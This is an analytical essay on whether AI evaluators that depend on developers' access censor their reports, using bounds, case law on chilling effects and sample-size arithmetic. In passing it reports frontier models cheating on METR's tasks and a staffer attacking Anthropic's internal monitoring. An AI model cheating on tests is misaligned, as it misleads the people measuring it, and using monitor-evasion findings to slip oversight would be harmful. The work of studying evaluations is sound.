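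An evaluator may fear a developer's reaction without that fear changing its report. If the uncertainty interval was so wide that any competent author would have declined to draw a conclusion, dependence on the developer had no effect, however nervous this author was. Dependence can also change a report without fear, because an evaluator that relies on a developer's staff to explain the data may sincerely come to share their view of the risk. Its report would then be milder than an independent one, but not self-censored. An accuser therefore has to show both that the independent report would have been different and that the evaluator's concern about the developer's reaction was the reason.

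### How wide the range is without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to work with missing outcomes without guessing them. The researcher reports the full range of answers that the data and the stated assumptions allow, rather than a single estimate. The lowest and highest answers in that range are called bounds.

In an invented case, dependent evaluators have published 12 reports, four of which contain an adverse finding. The reports don't show how many would contain one if the same evaluators had been independent. It could be any number from none to all 12, or 0 to 100 per cent. Since the observed share is 33 per cent, independence could change it by anywhere from −33 to +67 percentage points. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) sets out Manski's 1990 result that the range is always this wide, and always includes zero, if the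 researcher assumes nothing about the missing outcomes. It includes zero because each unwritten report might have matched the written one. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, which would be the same with adverse findings in 400 reports out of 1,200.

Now assume that dependence never adds an adverse finding. The four critical reports would then have been critical anyway, and the other eight could have gone either way. Without dependence, between 33 and 100 per cent of the reports would have been critical, so dependence lowered the share by between 0 and 67 percentage points. Manski introduced assumptions of this kind in 1997. In *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022), which concerns the choice of treatments, the equivalent is that the treatment benefits everyone. For evaluators the assumption is plausible but not certain,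 because an evaluator anxious to look tough might print a complaint it would otherwise have thought too trivial. A critic who makes the assumption excludes that possibility without testing it.

Narrowing the range further requires more information or stronger assumptions. Suppose there are also ten reports by independent evaluators with equally good access, and five of them contain an adverse finding. Every row of the table after the first still assumes that dependence never adds an adverse finding.

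| Further assumption | Effect, in percentage points | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption at all | −33 to 67 | Nothing |
| Dependence never adds an adverse finding | 0 to 67 | False if evaluators sometimes criticise to look tough |
| An audit has shown that three of the eight uncritical reports had nothing to find | 0 to 42 | The auditor must be skilled, well informed and independent |
| The authors of five uncritical reports are truthful when they deny that dependence made a difference | 0 to 25 | Readers must trust the people under suspicion, and their self-knowledge |
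| The dependent evaluators' models had no more wrong with them than the others | 0 to 17 | False if developers show their most troubling models only to evaluators they trust |
| The dependent evaluators' models had no less wrong with them than the others | 17 to 67 | False if independent evaluators pick models they already suspect |
| The two groups of models were equally bad | 17 | Both of the objections above must fail, or cancel out exactly |
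| Documents prove that one uncritical report lost an adverse finding to dependence | 8 to 67 | Someone must obtain the documents and establish the reason |

To prove that dependence has an effect, a critic needs a range that starts above zero. Trusting the denials or the audit lowers the top of the range, which limits how bad the problem can be, but leaves the bottom at zero. Two people can read the same 22 reports and arrive at ranges of 0 to 17 points and 17 to 67 points because they disagree about which evaluators got the worse models, a question they could investigate.

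*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how each added assumption changes the bounds, so that readers can see which assumptions made an answer narrow. The reason is a principle of Manski's, which *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The most precise answer in the table, exactly 17 points, is also the easiest for a sceptic to reject.

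All of these figures concern one crude measure, whether a report contains any adverse finding, and ignore how many findings are missing from it.

### How lawyers have argued about unspoken words

American lawyers have argued since the 1950s about how to prove that somebody would have spoken. A law or government practice has a chilling effect when it deters people from saying things they have a right to say. Most later writers start from the account in Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) summarises as a theory of deterrence. On this theory, a rational person who knows that a statement is lawful may still keep quiet for fear of punishment, because courts make mistakes. Schauer counted the loss of a government benefit as a punishment, along with fines and prison. In a 1964 libel case, the Supreme Court worried that critics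 of officials would withhold criticism they believed to be true because they doubted they could prove it in court. An evaluator that drops a true but hard-to-defend claim about a developer is in much the same position.

The comparison is limited because developers are not governments. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, distinguishes fear of the state from fear of private reactions such as boycotts or dismissal, and notes that the law ordinarily accepts private consequences for speech. A developer that stops inviting a critic is probably within its rights. The cases are useful here as examples of what judges and scholars have accepted as proof.

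Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, thinks they have accepted too little. She argues that a claim of chill depends on predicting how speakers would behave "under counterfactual conditions", and that both detecting the chill and choosing a remedy run into "intractable empirical difficulties". According to Penney, she called the evidence behind such claims "flimsy". She objects to deriving precise legal rules from chill, but she does not deny that it is real, and she thinks it would be unsound to dismiss the fear merely because nobody can measure it. By the same reasoning, one could believe that dependence affects evaluators and still reject a confident claim about how much, or about which report it affected.

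The U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes demanded far more than a plausible fear. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs said that the mere existence of an Army system for collecting information on civilian political activity chilled their speech. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a subjective chill was no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists' organisations and human rights groups feared that the government was intercepting their international calls. They had stopped some conversations and paid to protect others. The Court rejected their suit, again by five to four, holding that they could not create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that was not "certainly impending".

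Both rulings concerned who may bring a case, not whether anyone had kept quiet. Still, the standard is useful to apply to claims of self-censorship by evaluators. To meet it, a critic would need something like a withdrawn invitation, an explicit threat or an identifiable finding that disappeared. METR's footnote would probably fail, since it identifies neither the claims nor the companies.

The lawyer for the plaintiffs in *Laird* conceded that they were not themselves "cowed and chilled" and said that they represented millions of less courageous Americans. The Court took the concession as a reason to doubt that they had a case. Askin, who argued the case for them, recalls in *Chilling Effect* (2009) that they did not count as chilled because they had been willing to identify themselves by suing. Evaluators who speak openly about pressure face a similar difficulty, because speaking shows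 that the pressure has not silenced them, and the people with the most to report may be the least likely to come forward.

In other cases the Court has required hardly any proof. When it struck down an Arizona scheme for funding election candidates, it had no evidence that anyone had spoken less, and remarked that "it is never easy to prove a negative". The *Texas Law Review* article *Chill* compares such rulings with *Laird* and *Clapper* and concludes that justices invoke chill when it helps them and call it speculative when it doesn't. It proposes making chill easier to establish, because society loses when people keep quiet. Kinsley (2020), in a different article also titled *Chill*, would drop the doctrine and ask how a hypothetical statement would fare under the law in question. One could similarly imagine an evaluator's harsh report and read the contract to see what the developer could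 do to it. This avoids guessing at anyone's psychology, but it measures the developer's power, not whether the evaluator holds back.

### Whether the lack of proof can count as proof

Penney answers the sceptics partly by pointing to better evidence. Researchers have since documented chilling effects in several settings. In one survey, 28 per cent of writers said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. These studies make it more plausible that people in general hold back, but they can't establish that a particular evaluator did.

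Penney also argues that people who feel watched or threatened mostly keep talking but say what they think others expect, rather than calculating the risks and falling silent. The theory predicts that threats work better when they are personal. If so, AI evaluators would be more vulnerable, because there are only a handful of them and every developer knows them by name. The effect would also be harder to see, because a conforming evaluator would still produce full-length reports with the expected tests and tone.

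People who claim that AI evaluators censor themselves can reply that a strong chilling effect would produce a lack of proof, because it would silence the people who could prove it. This is a fair answer to anyone who argues that no proof means no problem. But the lack of proof does not support the accusation, because there would also be no proof if no evaluator were holding back.

A short calculation shows how little the silence can do. Start with a 50 per cent suspicion that evaluators hold back, and suppose that false proof never turns up. If the chill is so strong that real proof would surface only 1 per cent of the time, then finding none lowers the suspicion to 49.7 per cent. If proof would surface 40 per cent of the time, finding none lowers it to 37.5 per cent. The stronger the imagined chill, the less the silence counts against it, but the suspicion never rises above where it began.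 This holds for any numbers, because a person's present suspicion has to equal the average of what it would be with proof and without it, weighted by how likely each is:

P(chill) = P(chill | proof) × P(proof) + P(chill | no proof) × P(no proof).

The absence of proof must lower the suspicion at least a little if proof would raise it. In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court rejected a legal argument similar to the bolder reply, holding that it could not let these plaintiffs sue just because otherwise nobody might be able to.

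Evaluators' silence could be evidence of self-censorship if unafraid evaluators would have spoken out more, for instance by complaining publicly about developers far more often than real evaluators do. A critic who argues this has to show how often people complain when they have nothing to lose.

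## Check who was given access and how many reports exist

An evaluator's reports on companies that gave it nothing can show how it writes when it has nothing to lose. METR has written a few such reports. In November 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 reports on particular models, each labeled "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The table adds a column for weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it without asking the developer.

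| Date | Models | Developer | Weights | METR's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | OpenAI, Anthropic | Closed | Partnership |
| 7 August 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
| 30 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Anthropic | Closed | Partnership |
| 31 January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
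| 12 February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Open | No company involvement |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
| 5 March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | No company involvement |
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 | Anthropic | Closed | Partnership |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
| 27 June 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen models | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Open | No company involvement |
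| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | Partnership |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | Partnership |

Twelve of the reports come from partnerships. Seven of these cover OpenAI's models, three cover Anthropic's, and two cover both. The other three reports cover Chinese models.

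### Why the DeepSeek and Qwen reports make a poor comparison

The list has no partnership report on a Chinese model and no report without company involvement on an American one. If the three reports turned out harsher than the twelve, METR's freedom from the developer could be the reason, but so could the company, the country or the open weights. Statisticians call this confounding. In a spreadsheet of these reports, the columns for "no company involvement", "Chinese" and "open weights" would be identical, so no statistical method could separate their effects, even with a hundred more reports of the same two kinds.

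The models also differed in ability. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put V3's dangerous autonomous capabilities on a par with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below o1. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 roughly level with the frontier models of September 2024, about six months behind. In June 2025, METR found that DeepSeek's newest models matched the frontier of late 2024. Evaluators have less to be alarmed about in less capable models, whether or not they depend on the developer. Someone who counted alarming capabilities in the two groups might therefore mistakenly conclude that METR goes easier on companies it doesn't need. Such a comparison could also mislead in the other direction, by making METR seem to go easier on companies it does need.

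METR still had something to lose, even with "no company involvement". It needed nothing from DeepSeek, but it needed OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with DeepSeek and would have little reason to object to a report that a Chinese rival was behind. Nothing suggests that METR wrote with them in mind, but the counterfactual report has to come from an evaluator with no developer to please, so METR's report doesn't qualify.

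For the same reason, reports on American models without company involvement would be useful but not decisive. METR says it occasionally tests models after release without their developers' involvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post that isn't among the 15, presents METR's evaluations of public models. But OpenAI can read such a post and remember it when METR next asks for access.

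The list is also only a partial record of METR's work. METR says that xAI has given it access and free usage, and Google and Meta took part in its spring 2026 pilot, yet none of these companies' models appears in the table. That doesn't mean anyone suppressed a report, since METR also uses access for research and engineering, and the pilot led to an industry-wide report. A separate list includes METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and an exercise in which, according to METR, a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

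METR now adds to its list of model reports slowly. An earlier version of the list, *Evaluation reports*, had 13 entries and ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR published nine of the reports in 2025 but only two in 2026 up to November, as it took on more reviews of the companies themselves. The sample will probably not be large enough soon.

### How choosing evaluators can look like silencing them

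Suppose that ten evaluators work with developers and write equally many reports. Five are blunt and criticise the model in 60 per cent of their reports. The other five are cautious and do so in 20 per cent. Overall, 40 per cent of reports contain criticism. Then the developers stop inviting four of the blunt evaluators. The average for the six that remain is

(60 + 5 × 20) ÷ 6 = 27 per cent.

Criticism has fallen by a third, yet every evaluator writes exactly as it did before. A reader who tracked only the average might think that evaluators had become afraid. This mistake is called survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that remain while forgetting the ones that dropped out.

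Following each evaluator separately avoids this problem. If the six who remain criticise as often as they used to, the average fell because of who left. If their own rates also fell, something changed their reports, and self-censorship becomes a possible explanation, since the five cautious evaluators have just watched four colleagues lose their access. The public misses out on criticism in both cases, but the remedy differs. Protecting evaluators from retaliation does little good if nobody invites the blunt ones, and the better remedy may be to have someone other than the developer choose who gets access.

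Selection can also raise the average. If the developers wanted credibility and dropped four of the cautious evaluators, the average would rise to 53 per cent without any evaluator becoming braver.

### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. In October Anthropic added METR and said it was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said an evaluator needs expertise and independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. OpenAI named its four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire,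 METR and Transluce.

Some critics think the companies are choosing friendly evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections around the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities set up evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He says he objects to this structure, not to anyone's conduct. In his later post, he cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the spring pilot, which covered OpenAI. The standard disclosure checklist in the pilot's report doesn't mention the researcher's earlier job.

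Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives, not only outsiders, consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies.

Others think the companies chose evaluators whose findings would be trusted. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's selections "Four Good Picks" and the partners credible. The evaluators' records give this view some support. OpenAI picked METR three months after METR had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic brought METR in after the harsh review in May. Mowshowitz also relays a report that Goodfire had turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which a company desperate to please OpenAI would be unlikely to do. He adds that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers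 of the results. As for the personal ties, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

Both views predict nearly the same list of evaluators, so these choices don't settle the matter. Few organisations can do the work, and those that can tend to have former colleagues at the developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its pilot at OpenAI builds on earlier joint research into preventing models from scheming. That record is a good reason to hire Apollo, but a company that wanted an evaluator it was comfortable with would look for the same thing.

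A shortlist would be much more informative than the list of winners. If a company considered twelve evaluators and picked the four with the gentlest records, a random draw would pick those four only once in 495 times. A single round could then be real evidence, if someone had ranked the records before learning who won.

It isn't clear which company an evaluator with ties to AI companies would favor. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, OpenAI's main rival partly owns Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, and any bias might make Goodfire's reports on OpenAI harsher. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

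Developers can continue to influence who does an evaluation, what they can access and what they can publish after letting an evaluator in. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to work to. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will cover only released models. Transluce intends to publish the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. If other evaluators did the same, outsiders could begin to study selection with data.

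### Evaluators that refuse and companies that leave

Some selection happens without a developer excluding anyone. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that access was very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz collected reactions from former OpenAI safety researchers who found the conditions unacceptable.

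People who feel this strongly might turn down an invitation on the same terms. The public would then read only reports by evaluators that accepted the restrictions. These evaluators may be just as honest as the ones that refused, and more patient. But if evaluators that accept restrictions also tend to write more gently, the published reports will be gentler on average even though no evaluator softened its report.

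Funding also affects which reports get written. Transluce and METR take no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for these assessments, so they need another source of income, and many evaluators get theirs from the charities that Bak-Coleman objects to. An evaluator without money from either the companies or the charities may never produce a report.

In its spring pilot, METR let companies withdraw silently, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started alongside the four in the report. METR had good reason to offer this option, since the companies were trying something new and might otherwise have declined to join.

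A company's undisclosed withdrawal is harder to notice than a redaction because it removes the company's whole assessment. For example, eight companies might join an exercise, four of them with a serious problem. If two of those four withdraw because they expect a bad assessment, a completely frank report on the remaining six will show that two of them, or 33 per cent, have a serious problem, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

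If readers knew that two companies had left, they could work out that the figure was between 25 per cent (two of eight), if neither had a problem, and 50 per cent (four of eight), if both did. If they don't know how many left, they can't put a useful upper limit on it. An evaluator could publish how many companies started without naming them, though with so few frontier developers, readers might still guess the names.

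### What 15 reports can show

Even without these problems, METR's 15 reports would be too few for a fair comparison. In an invented example, all three reports without company involvement contain an adverse finding, but only four of the twelve partnership reports do. The gap between 100 per cent and 33 per cent looks enormous, but it is based on only 15 reports.

To see whether it could be luck, treat the label "no company involvement" as three stickers that someone has placed at random on the 15 reports. There are 455 ways to choose three reports out of 15. Seven of the reports contain an adverse finding, and there are 35 ways to choose three from those seven. The chance that all three stickers land on adverse reports is therefore

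35 ÷ 455 = 0.077,

or about one in 13. This is the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test: the probability of a result at least this extreme, in the direction the critic expects, if the label made no difference. Researchers conventionally ask for 0.05 or less. So even a perfect score among the independent reports falls short. If one partnership report moved from adverse to favourable, leaving three of twelve, the figure would be 20 ÷ 455, or 0.044, and the critic could announce a significant result. The outcome would hang on how somebody had classified one report.

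A small sample is also poor evidence that evaluators aren't censoring themselves. Suppose independent evaluators report adverse findings half the time and dependence cuts this to 30 per cent. With three reports against twelve, the test would detect the difference only about 7 per cent of the time, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from a non-significant result.

The probability of detecting a real effect is called power, and researchers usually plan for 80 per cent. To detect a fall from 50 to 30 per cent with that power, allowing a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in either direction, the number of reports needed in each group is

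(1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 0.4 is the average of the two rates, and the square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of reports needed. Two groups of 93 make 186 reports, which would take more than 20 years at METR's 2025 pace of nine a year, its busiest so far. Half of the reports would also have to come from independent evaluators.

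### Why more reports from the same evaluator help so little

The figure of 93 is also based on treating every report as a separate piece of evidence, as if each came from a different evaluator. But evaluators reuse their tests, their house style and often their staff, so someone who has read one of their reports can partly predict the next.

Statisticians use a correlation to measure how alike an evaluator's reports are. It is 0 if two reports from the same evaluator are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always agree. If the correlation is 0.3 and 40 per cent of all reports are critical, the chance that an evaluator's next report is critical is 58 per cent after a critical one and 28 per cent after an uncritical one.

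The number of reports needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of reports per evaluator and *r* is the correlation. With ten reports each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so each group needs about 344 reports instead of 93. Each group would then need about 34 evaluators, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members in all.

The value of 0.3 is a guess, and nobody has enough reports to measure it. In the earlier example, the difference between the blunt and cautious evaluators gives a correlation of about 0.17, which would reduce the requirement to roughly 233 reports per group, still far more than are available.

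Dividing an evaluator's reports by the same factor gives the number of separate reports they are worth.

| Reports from one evaluator | Worth this many separate reports, if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| Any number | Never more than 3.33 |

After the first few reports from an evaluator, later ones mostly confirm the habits already seen. A critic who wants to know whether dependent evaluators are gentler than independent ones therefore needs reports from more evaluators, and additional METR reports are a poor substitute.

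With very few evaluators, extra reports can't lower the p-value below a fixed minimum. Suppose three dependent evaluators and three independent ones write a thousand reports each, and every independent evaluator turns out harsher than every dependent one. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six to call independent, and only one gives this perfect split, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. Adding one evaluator to each group raises the number of ways to 70 and lowers the minimum to about 0.014.

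All three of METR's reports without company involvement appeared between February and June 2025. In those months METR also published three partnership reports, on GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7, and o3 and o4-mini. Comparing only these six reports would avoid most of the changes in METR's methods over the years, but with three reports in each group, only a perfect split could reach a p-value of 0.05.

An evaluator's habits help in one design, where the same evaluator writes some reports while it depends on a developer and others while it doesn't. Its habits then affect both groups and cancel out. With a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 65 reports per group instead of 93. METR's list partly fits this design, since METR wrote all 15 reports. But the result would apply only to METR, and the confounding with country, company and ability would remain.

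### Decide what counts before reading the reports

A researcher has to classify each report before counting it, which can be difficult. In November, METR considered the risk from Anthropic's models low but thought crossing the early warning threshold was plausible. That review would count as favourable if scored on its conclusion about risk, but adverse if scored on the threshold. METR's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was only marginally better than V3 is reassuring about safety but rather embarrassing for a company selling a new model.

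Both ways of scoring are defensible, so choosing between them after seeing the results can lead to a false finding. Suppose that evaluators don't censor themselves and a researcher tries ten measures: any adverse finding, the number of them, the tone of the summary, the length of the caveats, and so on. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and they are unrelated, the chance that at least one gives a "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent. An honest researcher can make this mistake, because after reading the reports it is natural to feel that the measure that gave a significant result is the one that captures the problem.

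Analysts have the same freedom in deciding which documents count as reports. The invented result was three out of three against four out of 12. Adding three of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, all scored as adverse, brings the partnership group to seven out of 15 and raises the p-value from 0.077 to 120 ÷ 816, or 0.147. A defender of evaluators can argue that the reviews belong in the sample because they contain some of METR's strongest criticism, while a critic can argue that they are a different kind of document. Each would be tempted to choose an argument after seeing how the reviews change the result.

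The usual protection is to write down the scoring rule and the list of eligible reports in advance, and to publish the results of every measure tried. It is a little late to do this for METR, because anyone qualified to write the rule has probably read its reports. They could develop the rule on another evaluator's work and then apply it unchanged to METR's. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's contributions to system cards, including one on GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, and these might be suitable. The scorers shouldn't know which company a report is about, though a specialist would recognise many models from their scores alone.

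### What a single case can still establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something has happened, so none of this arithmetic applies to that question. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee who had asked about the gaps in METR's November assessment. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the redactions removed commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers, and declined to give the committee the missing material. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. METR had already described the redactions in the assessment itself. Because both parties agree, company redaction is established in this case.

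The letter is not evidence of self-censorship. Showing self-censorship would also require proof of the evaluator's reasons. For one report, that proof could come from test logs, successive drafts and messages between colleagues, or from a detailed account by someone who was there, if the documents supported it.

Transluce's pilot may provide part of such a record. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is to receive the complete findings, while the public gets a version from which OpenAI can ask for redactions. Anyone who could read both would see what was missing from the public version, but not anything Transluce had left out of both.

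A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. The May review by METR disproves the claim that dependent evaluators never criticise. Anthropic could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the review appeared uncut, so a right to block publication isn't always used.

A single case can't show how common self-censorship is, and a short clean record doesn't rule it out. Suppose an auditor with access to every draft and message checked all 15 of METR's reports and found no self-censorship. Even if those reports were as good as a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, because at that rate 15 reports in a row would be clean about one time in 20.

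## Separate holding back from weaker testing

Suppose two evaluators test the same model, and the one that depends on the developer reports lower ability than the independent one. It may have held something back, or it may have tested an earlier version of the model, given it less computing power or scored its answers more strictly. Honest evaluators can disagree widely for reasons like these. METR's reports show that even a single evaluator can get very different figures for the same model by changing how it tests.

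### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended, and it averages over easy and hard cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

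The curve that METR fits to the results is logistic:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, *h* was 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR estimated that the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two figures make *b* about 0.8, so the model should still succeed at roughly 30 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Because the curve is this flat, a few extra successes on long tasks can move *h* by an hour.

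That happened when METR dealt with cheating. It checked 385 of the model's runs, judged that 14 had succeeded by cheating, and scored those as failures. Rescoring about 4 per cent of the runs shortened the time horizon by more than an hour. METR also tried other variations.

| What METR did | Time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|
| Used its standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Dropped seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
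| Counted cheating as success | 3 h 48 min |
| Dropped the faulty tasks and counted cheating as success | About 5 h 15 min |
| Replaced its own agent software with OpenAI's Codex | Under 1 h (rough estimate, slightly different tasks) |

Much of the width of the published interval, 75 to 350 minutes, comes from which tasks happened to be in the suite. The interval doesn't account for a change of agent software, and the estimate with Codex is below 75 minutes.

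The scoring rule mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Both rules are defensible, because copying the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the task. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

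METR's standard rule, which treats cheating as failure, gives the lowest figure. But METR had applied the same rule to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, so it didn't invent the rule to make GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator might word its tasks differently, see less cheating, and never have to choose how to score it.

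Analysts can disagree even about how to measure human performance. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An evaluator's comparison of two models is often more reliable than its figure for either one, because the same measurement choices affect both.

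### Versions, filters, tools and budgets

Two evaluators may have tested different models even if both reports use the same name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. An evaluator with only the older version could have honestly reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack.

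Safety filters can make as much difference. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards for the test, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on. Someone who tried the same attack with the public version might see mostly refusals and honestly report a much weaker model.

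Evaluators also surround a model with software that gives it tools, prompts it and manages its attempts. When METR (2026) moved from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while OpenAI o3's fell from 94 to 78. Of these two changes, only o3's was statistically significant, so some of this is luck. On a newer set of tasks, the difference for o3 almost vanished, so a researcher can't just add a fixed correction for the software. The choice of tasks matters too. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR adopted the newer set.

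The computing budget is often the largest difference. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the model could use at least 10 million tokens. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it hides the abilities that worry people most. But more computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

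Evaluators also decide how many times a model may answer and whether to tell it when an answer is wrong. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that letting models resubmit improved scores on every test where they studied this. Feedback helped most on a set of expert-level questions and a set of software repairs. They recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, but note that matching budgets doesn't guarantee that either model's test brought out everything it could do.

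A higher score is not always more accurate. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that an evaluator will overstate a model's ability if it tunes its prompts on the tasks it later uses for scoring. AISI and METR therefore tune on one set of tasks and score on another.

### Time, hidden reasoning and refusals

Evaluators often have very little time to test a model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automated tests fit into a few days, but AISI has little confidence that they reach the limit of what a model can do. Work by human experts can take several weeks.

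METR got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and received the version that became final on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. An outsider who waits for the release has no such deadline, so dependent evaluators can have worse conditions than independent ones in this respect.

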